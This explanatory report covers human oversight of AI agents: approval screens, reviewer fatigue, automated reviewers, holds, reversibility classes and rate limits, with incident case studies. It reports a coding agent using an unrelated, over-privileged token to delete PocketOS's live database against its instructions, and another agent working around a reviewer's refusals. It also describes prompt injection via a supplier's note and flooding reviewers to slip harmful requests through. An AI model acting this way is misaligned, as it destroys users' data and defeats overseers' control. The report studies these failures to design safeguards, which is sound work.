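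*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for two warning signs, both visible in ordinary records: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. A sales manager with a quarterly target, for example, is a bad choice to review an agent's discounts.

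### What a request for review should show

Reviewers can't properly judge an action if the approval prompt doesn't show what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of research and commercial systems, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. In one case with an uninformative prompt, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

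A poor request from the refund agent might name a function and a file, add that the agent wants to "complete pending refunds", and ask for a yes or no. A good one would show:

- **The effect.** The file sends $500,000 in 2,500 payments.
- **The target.** None of the account numbers matches the customer's record.
- **Whether anyone can undo it.** The company can cancel the file until 5 p.m., but can't recall the money after that.

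The third item is the easiest to forget. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study cared about it, and they recommend that prompts state whether and how a user can reverse an action.

Sometimes an action is wrong only because of what the agent did before it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

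To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
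| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The added benefit of stating the effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Stating the effect made no difference for violations that depended on a series of earlier steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

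Better screens also take longer to read. The median decision took twice as long with the best screen as with the plain one, so a reviewer could handle roughly half as many requests an hour. A company that improves its screens without sending reviewers fewer requests may end up with a longer queue, which could lead reviewers to hurry.

The agent usually writes the description that the reviewer reads, and it can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that the surrounding program show its own warning before the agent's description and display any hidden characters that could disguise a command. On a locked phone, a notification should allow the user to refuse but not to approve. Hossain and colleagues add that approval should cover only the exact action on the screen. If the agent changes the payout file afterwards, the system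 has to ask again.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. It recommends highlighting the main points and keeping the rest available to open. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second person, and the system should then normally block the action.

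### Choosing which requests people see

If reviewers' attention runs out, sending them fewer requests could help them stop more harmful commands. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 commands, many of them ambiguous or disguised. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous commands that went through was 57% when the reviewer saw every command and 42% when the reviewer saw only the 64% that looked riskiest.

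Attackers can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never under one that sent 26%. All of these results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and no human took part. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also used simulated reviewers. Flooding them with requests always worked without a limit on the number of prompts, and worked 45% to 60% of the time with one. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

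A simple comparison makes this more precise. Let s be the share of harmful requests that a filter passes to people, h the share of those that people refuse when they see a short list, and g the share they would refuse if they saw everything. Assuming that whatever the filter doesn't pass on goes ahead, the short list stops more harm when

s × h > g

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after many prompts. If those are the values of h and g, the filter has to pass on at least 29% of harmful requests to reviewers to be worth using. But testers refused 13.6% over the whole experiment, and if that is the right value for g, the filter has to pass on 80%. In either case, reviewers would stop only about one harmful request in six even with a perfect filter, so the requests they see need to be better as well as fewer.

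The stakes can determine which actions people review. AWS suggests letting agents read without asking, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Some products ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. People then make one substantial decision, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they engage with it. The drawback is that an agent may depart from its plan.

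Reviewers can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type through. AWS accepts this for routine work if each permission covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it, but it advises against blanket permissions. Software should not infer standing permission from a long run of approvals, because Salerno and colleagues found that these may reflect fatigue or a deadline. For the same reason, a run of approvals is weak grounds for promoting an agent to a higher permission level.

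Every filter leaves some requests unreviewed. If the refund company reviews only payments above $1,000, an agent that has read the wrong column can still send 2,500 wrong refunds of $200 each. People should therefore also check a random sample of the requests that the filter let through, so that the company doesn't learn about the filter's mistakes only from its customers.

### Automated first reviewers

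Software can review every request without fatigue or a long queue. Anthropic's automated reviewer, "auto mode", blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline during a session. In August 2026 the company made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. A language model then makes a quick decision on each remaining action, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reconsiders the blocked ones more carefully. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't see the results of the tool calls either, because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

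The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

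Later tests gave better results, but Anthropic, which sells the product, ran or commissioned them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

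AWS is more cautious about language models in this role. If a model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker may use that content to make the model rate a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS therefore wants final decisions to follow fixed rules. Hossain and colleagues' system uses such rules. It records which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's instructions, without consulting a language model. In tests with two small models as agents, it cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. With each model, it also prevented four legitimate runs from finishing. When some records were missing, its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

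An automated reviewer can either block a request or pass it to a person. The model in Yan's experiment picked out every overreaching action, but participants approved 46% of them. If a system that detects 89% of harmful requests passed the detected ones to people who approve at that rate, it would stop only 48% of all harmful requests. Blocking avoids these mistaken approvals, but the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. Anthropic's system tells the agent not to work around a block and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

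Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even though its testers refused few dangerous commands. Those testers were clicking through routine prompts in someone else's project. Their situation was very different from that of an engineer who gets two requests a week, sees their full effect and will have to repair any damage. No study described here has measured how many mistakes such an engineer would catch.

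## Holding an action before it becomes final

Even an alert reviewer depends on software to keep the action from becoming final during the review. A hold can fail if it covers only one of the ways to perform an action, or if people can't see what they are supposed to object to.

### The steps of a hold

Suppose the refund agent submits a payout file to a payment system that holds such files. The hold has five steps:

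1. Request: the payment system stores an exact copy of the file and sends no money.
2. Classification: software decides whether the action needs a hold, and for how long.
3. Announcement: the system tells the people who can object what the file will do, when it becomes final and how to cancel it.
4. Objection window: the file waits while they check it.
5. Execution or cancellation: if nobody has objected, the system sends the file it stored. Otherwise it discards the file and tells the agent why.

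The stored copy ensures that the system pays only what people have checked. The clock should start when the alert goes out. If it starts with the request and the alert never goes out, the window passes without anyone knowing. The agent must not be able to shorten the window with its own credential. When the window ends, the system should check that the action is still allowed, so that if a company withdraws an agent's credential at noon, the files the agent submitted that morning don't go out at five.

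### Holding back the effect or applying it reversibly

The payment system moves no money until the window closes. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, does something similar with "staged changes", which Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway collects a user's changes to a project, shows what they would alter, and applies nothing until the user deploys them. This is an approval rule, because the changes wait indefinitely if nobody acts.

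A system can also apply the action immediately in a form it can undo, and make it final later. The usual example is soft delete, which hides the data right away but destroys it only after a set period.

People are more likely to notice a mistaken soft delete than a mistaken scheduled deletion, and they respond sooner, but the soft delete does some harm from the start. If an agent soft-deletes a database that customers are using, the application breaks within seconds and somebody investigates. If the system only schedules the deletion, everything keeps working until the window closes, and only the announcement warns people.

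Payments and messages have no such provisional form. A sender can't withdraw an email after it reaches a customer, for example, so the system has to hold these actions before they take effect.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which Railway hosted. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* and blamed both Cursor and Railway.

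The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway's software required no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds.

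When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Models may be wrong about their own behaviour, but this account fits the events. The agent would probably have rated this deletion as harmless, which shows why classification shouldn't depend on the agent.

Nobody can intervene within nine seconds, but Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a one-hour hold would probably have saved the database. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its web dashboard, but the same request through its API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request.

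The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane blamed Railway for storing them in the same volume. According to the Railway documentation he quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said the request also triggered deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore them itself.

It fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

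Railway recovered the data in two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April and describes it as apparently complete. The data presumably came from the separate off-site backups Railway keeps for disasters such as hardware failure. Customers can't use those backups without Railway's staff, whereas the dashboard's undo would have taken Crane a few clicks.

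### Covering every route and the backups

Railway changed the API so that all deletions are now soft deletes with a 48-hour window, and it also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

Under the old arrangement, someone deleting a volume in the dashboard could see its name and had to click through a warning, though dashboard users were the least likely to need that protection. An agent with a token used a route that had no warning or hold. A company that wants to hold an action should therefore list every way to produce the same result, including old interfaces it no longer recommends. The safest place for a hold is in the storage system itself, below all the interfaces, where a forgotten interface can't bypass it.

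Railway also encourages agents to connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. These limits can only constrain agents that use the service, so Abdelwahab's claim that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and called the API directly.

Crane proposed that Railway require confirmation for destructive operations, such as having the user type the volume's name or approve the request by text message. An agent can type a volume's name as easily as a person can, so a text message to someone's phone is better, provided the agent can't read it.

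An agent with access to the database could also destroy data without deleting the volume. If it emptied every table or overwrote every customer's address, soft delete would only preserve the damaged data. Undoing the damage requires point-in-time recovery, which returns the data to an earlier moment. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced a preview of it in September for MySQL, a widely used database system.

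The 48 hours may also be too short for data that people seldom use. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers depended on the database. If an old archive were deleted, the 48 hours could pass over a weekend before anyone noticed.

### Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

Cloud companies had longer holds for some deletions well before agents became common. AWS's KMS service stores encryption keys. According to AWS text reproduced in the documentation of Amazonka, a programming library, destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unrecoverable, with a narrow exception for keys that have copies in other regions. An agent could therefore wipe out an archive by deleting one key, without deleting any files.

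AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default) before it deletes a key. The key becomes unusable at once, but an authorised user can cancel the deletion until the period ends. AWS logs the deletion when someone schedules it and again when it happens, so a monitoring program can raise an alert a week or more before the key is lost. The web console also shows when each key was last used.

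Unlike Railway before April 2026, AWS applies the same limits to programs. A request through the API can set a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, and the default is 30, according to AWS's *API ScheduleKeyDeletion*. An agent could still choose 7 days, but administrators can restrict the choice further, for example to 30 days only.

Disabling the key immediately is a good test of whether anyone needs it, since any application that does will start to fail. The test is less useful for a key that protects records opened only once a year, such as a company's tax records, because the application that reads them may not run until long after the 30 days are over.

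### Timelocks in blockchain governance

Blockchains provide more evidence about attackers, because the sums are large and the records are public. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and programs on it can move money automatically. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses such programs to let its members vote on how to run a service or spend a shared fund. Anyone who buys its tokens can usually vote. Many DAOs have a timelock, a program that holds an approved proposal for a fixed time before carrying it out.

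Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs. Of the 24 that vote directly on the blockchain, nine had no delay between approval and execution, and the others had one to three days. Even if nobody can cancel an approved proposal, a delay lets people who dislike it withdraw their money first. A company could similarly warn customers before an agent deletes old accounts, so that they can export their data.

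Stopping a proposal is harder. Pahari and colleagues count ten past attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to push through a harmful proposal. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At a sixth DAO, Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but didn't use it. Ten attacks is a small sample, but it is consistent with the formula, in which a delay is worthless unless somebody notices the problem and acts.

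The July 2024 attack on Compound, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), exploited voters' expectation that the attackers' proposals would keep failing. The first two failed, and fewer people voted against each new one. The third narrowly passed, with about 82% of the votes in its favour arriving in the last 34 minutes of voting. Nobody at Compound could veto it, and the DAO appointed someone with that power afterwards.

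Three other DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required number of votes late in the voting period. A hold on an agent's action could work similarly, with any late change to the request restarting the hold.

In two of the DAOs, some proposals pass unless enough members object. Pahari and colleagues note that only a trusted authority can start such a vote, because attackers could otherwise exhaust the members with endless harmful proposals. An agent that can submit unlimited requests under an objection rule creates the same problem, even if it isn't malicious.

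### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost its funds on 17 April 2022 despite having a delay before proposals took effect. Its emergency procedure allowed a proposal with a two-thirds majority to take effect after 24 hours. The normal delay was seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*.

Rekt's *Beanstalk* recounts that the attacker filed two proposals the day before the attack, one to take all the money and the other to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Once the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, and used the roughly $1 billion to buy a two-thirds majority. In the same transaction, the attacker voted for the proposal to take the money and carried it out. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's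 profit at about $76 million.

The harmful proposal had therefore been public for about a day, but nobody could tell what it would do. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that it pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet placed any code. The attacker added the code only in the final transaction. A week's delay would have given people nothing more to inspect, though the empty address was itself suspicious in an emergency proposal. The system should have refused to start the delay until the code was public.

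The delay also came too early. It ran before the vote, when the proposal had little support and looked unlikely to pass, and nothing separated the vote from the execution. A timelock between the two would have given people a chance to react to the sudden majority. Similarly, the hold on an agent's request should start only when the request is complete and has every other permission it needs. Otherwise the agent could submit an empty payout file on Monday and fill in the payments on Tuesday, just before the hold expires.

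Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the developers shut off the voting system and paused the project after the theft. They could presumably have done so a day earlier if they had understood the proposal. Once the money was gone, they could only offer the thief a bounty for returning 90% of it (Morris, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, 2022).

### Choosing which actions to hold

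Holding every action would make an agent nearly useless, so the second step, classification, is very important. Waghmare and Sufi propose five reversibility classes, each with a default rule for how freely the agent may act. The examples come from the labels they gave existing tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading from a database |
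| R1, restorable | Restoring a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Saving a new version of code in a local repository |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | Running a command that changes a database |

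By these criteria, deleting a Railway volume through the API was at best R3 in April 2026, because recovery required Railway's staff. The new undo window brings it close to R1 for 48 hours after the deletion.

A tool's class can change depending on how the agent uses it. Waghmare and Sufi's software first assigns each request the class of the tool's most harmful use, and lowers it only if the request matches a specific safe pattern. It puts unknown tools in R4. An operator can also lower the class of a file edit by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the original class applies.

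The classes help show where holds are useful, though they don't prescribe them. An R1 action doesn't need a hold if the saved state lasts long enough for people to notice a mistake. Holds help most with R3 and R4 actions that a system can postpone, such as payments. If an R4 action could do great damage, an approval rule is safer.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has a simpler scheme with two stages (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since it could open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. The model is used only where fixed rules can't decide,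 but it can be wrong, and if a developer mistakenly labels an action "never", the system skips the check altogether.

Makers of tools that use the Model Context Protocol can label them, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their draft classes for 481 tools and found differences for 118. For 20 tools, the draft classes required approval but the makers' labels would have let an agent act without asking. For 41, the reverse was true. The draft classes contain errors too, so the comparison doesn't establish which was right, but an operator shouldn't rely on the maker's label alone.

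Waghmare and Sufi applied different rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how often each rule would interrupt the agent. The runs included 1,209 harmless ones and 29 in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
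| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also before sending data out, once it has read some | 1,904 | 29 |

The third rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the second, with only nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can contain stolen data. If page visits count as ordinary reading, the third rule catches 18, the same number as the second.

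Even so, the third rule produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run. If each request led to a 9.2-hour hold and the agent had to wait them out one at a time, the average task would take more than 14 hours longer. Operators therefore need narrower classes or shorter holds for most actions, as well as agents that can do other work while waiting.

### Whether the undo works

Applying an action now and finalising it later is safe only if the undo works. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo methods on files, a database, browsers and Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. Several standard methods failed, though the tests were small, usually with two to four examples of each case.

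In Git, the researchers recorded a change on the agent's behalf, followed by one from a colleague. The usual undo command then removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's. In the database, the agent's mistake was to create an unwanted table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database before the mistake and after the undo would have passed.

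A more selective undo avoided these losses. For text files, the researchers compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only what the agent had changed. In all four files, this preserved a colleague's edit to another paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the software made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

Whether an undo works can also depend on other software. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, they could recover the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They lost text in all three browsers when it was in an editor that supports formatting.

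PocketOS probably also had to deal with changes made after the mistake. It had been running on an old copy before its data came back, so the recovered database lacked any bookings made during that time. A company that relies on undo should practise it on data that people have kept using since the mistake.

### What a hold cannot repair

Restoring data doesn't undo a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the readers may remember it or have copied it. Zhai and colleagues note that the sender of a mistaken email can at best send a correction.

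The 48-hour undo that Railway had added in April did not protect its customers from an intruder in October 2026, because the intruder didn't need to delete anything. The intruder obtained and decrypted customers' variables, settings that often include passwords and API keys, from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Engineers became aware of the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit.

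Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, told users of the database service Prisma Postgres to assume that someone else had their passwords and to replace them. Users also had to disable the old passwords, which still worked after new ones were created.

Agents read constantly, so holding every read would be impractical. Companies therefore have to deny agents access to most secrets. They can also hold what an agent sends out after it reads something sensitive, as in the third rule above. This catches data on its way to outsiders but not data the agent misuses internally.

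A hold also can't restore the time people lose. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental companies had already spent a Saturday serving customers without it.

### Urgent exceptions

Some actions do more harm if delayed. A thief who has an agent's credential can keep using it until someone revokes it. Revoking a credential, pausing payments or shutting down an agent should take effect immediately, and this is usually safe because people can reverse it later with modest disruption.

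AWS separates the urgent part of an action from the irreversible part. Users can disable an encryption key at once if they fear an intruder is using it, but destroying the key takes at least seven days. There is little reason to hurry, because the intruder cannot use a disabled key.

Beanstalk's emergency procedure was much broader, since it could be used to move all the project's money. A power to pause the system would have covered many emergencies without giving an attacker a faster way to take the funds.

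The formula for the chance of stopping a harmful action gives a rough estimate of how much protection such an exception removes. With a mean response time of 4 hours and an 80% chance that someone notices, a 9.2-hour hold stops 72% of harmful payout files. A 30-minute hold for files marked "urgent" stops only about 9%. If one harmful file in ten is marked urgent by accident, the company still stops 66% overall. But a thief who controls the agent will mark every file urgent, so the company will stop only about 9% of them.

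An agent should therefore not be able to declare its own request urgent. If a payment can't wait, the company can require a manager's approval instead of the hold. Approval takes minutes if the manager is available, and if not, the money stays in the account.

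## Limiting how fast and how much an agent can do

Holds suit actions big enough to justify a wait, but an agent can also do damage through hundreds of small actions that nobody would hold individually. A rate limit slows this damage until someone stops the agent, and a cap limits the total even if nobody does.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, an algorithm from computer networking. Each token is a permit for one action and is unrelated to API tokens.

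1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r. When the bucket is full, the system discards them.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the system refuses the action or makes it wait.

In any period of length t, the agent can take at most b + rt actions, because it can use at most the b tokens in a full bucket and the rt tokens that arrive during that period.

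Suppose the refund agent's bucket holds up to 10 tokens and gains 6 an hour. After a quiet spell, the agent can issue ten refunds at once, but then only one every ten minutes. The company should set the refill rate r somewhat above the average number of genuine refunds per hour, or a backlog will grow. It should make the bucket size b large enough for a busy morning.

A simpler limit counts actions per clock hour and resets on the hour. An agent allowed ten refunds an hour could issue ten at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00. A bucket of ten emptied at 1:59 would still be nearly empty at 2:00.

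### A bound on the loss

If each action does at most h of harm, and people need time t to stop a faulty agent, then

loss ≤ (b + rt) × h

If the company takes three hours to respond, the refund agent can issue at most 10 + 6 × 3 = 28 refunds. At $200 each, these refunds cost the company at most $5,600. Without a limit, an agent that issues one refund a second would issue 10,800 refunds in the same three hours and pay out $2.16 million.

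Unlike the formula for the cheapest hold, this bound doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. It also helps the company decide what to improve, since halving the response time would lower the bound by $1,800, while halving the bucket size would lower it by $1,000.

The response time is still uncertain. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three hours, about one response in twenty takes more than nine hours, by which time the agent could have paid out $12,800. If nobody notices for a week, it could pay out $203,600.

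The limit can also help staff respond sooner. An agent issuing one refund a second empties the bucket in ten seconds, and the system can alert someone immediately instead of waiting for a half-hourly check. This only helps if normal work rarely empties the bucket, since otherwise staff will learn to ignore the alert.

### Where rate limits fail

A rate limit on actions gives little protection when one action can do all the harm, as in the PocketOS deletion. A limit of ten payout files at a time doesn't prevent the loss if the first one sends $500,000 to the wrong accounts.

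For payments, the solution is to count dollars. Network engineers similarly make large data packets use more tokens than small ones. A bucket that holds $2,000 and gains $1,200 an hour gives the same $5,600 bound for any mix of payments, and it blocks the $500,000 file. Deleting a database has no obvious dollar value, so it needs a hold or an approval rule.

Harm can also build up too slowly to trigger the limit. An agent that sends one wrong $200 refund an hour never empties its bucket, but it loses $144,000 in 30 days. Lowering r enough to prevent this would block genuine refunds too.

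A $10,000 cap would stop this agent, but it also counts correct refunds. If customers are owed $8,000 a day, the agent reaches the cap on the second day and someone has to reset it. If that person resets it every time without looking, the cap only limits the agent to $10,000 between resets. They should therefore check some of the refunds at each reset. The company could also set a much lower cap on refunds that are more likely to be wrong, such as those to accounts it has never paid before.

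Finally, a limit on each agent doesn't limit all of them together. Twenty agents with a bucket each could issue 560 wrong refunds in three hours, costing $112,000. The same problem arises if one agent has several credentials and the payment system counts each credential separately.

### One limit for many agents

A shared bucket or cap restores the original bound, as long as an agent can't get a new allowance by starting again. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that limits how much text agents may process by assigning each budget to a step of the work instead of to an agent. Retrying the step, restarting the agent or changing its identity therefore doesn't create a new budget. A global cap also limits the total across all steps.

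When agents share a limit, one faulty agent can use up the allowance and leave the others unable to work. A company can reduce this risk by also setting a smaller limit for each agent.

Agents that work at the same time can also exceed a badly programmed limit. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units for calls to a language model. Each call used 23 units, so the budget allowed only two. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the units used afterwards. In each of the 30 trials, all three agents passed the check before any use was recorded, and together they used 69 units.

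Khan then had the program lock the budget during the check and reserve 31 units, a cautious estimate, before each call. None of the 30 trials went over budget, but only one agent in each trial could make its call because the budget had no room for a second reservation. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the error works but not how often it happens. The same error could let two refund agents each see the last $200 under a cap and both pay it out.

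### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

In the United States, brokers with direct access to stock exchanges must have limits of this kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires controls designed to block orders that would take the total for any customer, or for the whole firm, above preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch orders that look like duplicates or that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

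Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its limits didn't stop it from trading, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function had stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the function.

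When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Many of these positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. If all the positions had built up in that account at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

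Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. They made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

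An automatic stop would not have required anyone to understand the fault. The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but too few on orders leaving it for the market. An agent's operator should likewise count actions after they pass through the last piece of software that can multiply them.

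The market-access rule did not prevent any of this, although Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that they complied. In that assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

Exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after a sharp price move. One of the shortest pauses came during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes.

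*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, on a fund manager who had started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. Because this rate limit was relative to volume, which rose to nearly eight times its earlier level per minute during the crash, the algorithm was allowed to sell faster as the market became more chaotic. An agent's rate limit should therefore be an absolute number.

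The E-mini's price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The five-second pause was designed to interrupt a chain of automatic sales. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. FIA, a futures industry body, explains that during the pause, new orders can arrive and the exchange can match them with the waiting stop-loss orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with allowing the orders that led to the recovery. Five seconds is too short for most people to understand a crash and decide what to do, but trading programs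 could presumably react in time.

CME Group has an interest in that conclusion, and a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports it, because the recovery began before the original seller had stopped. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause seems to have helped by letting buyers return.

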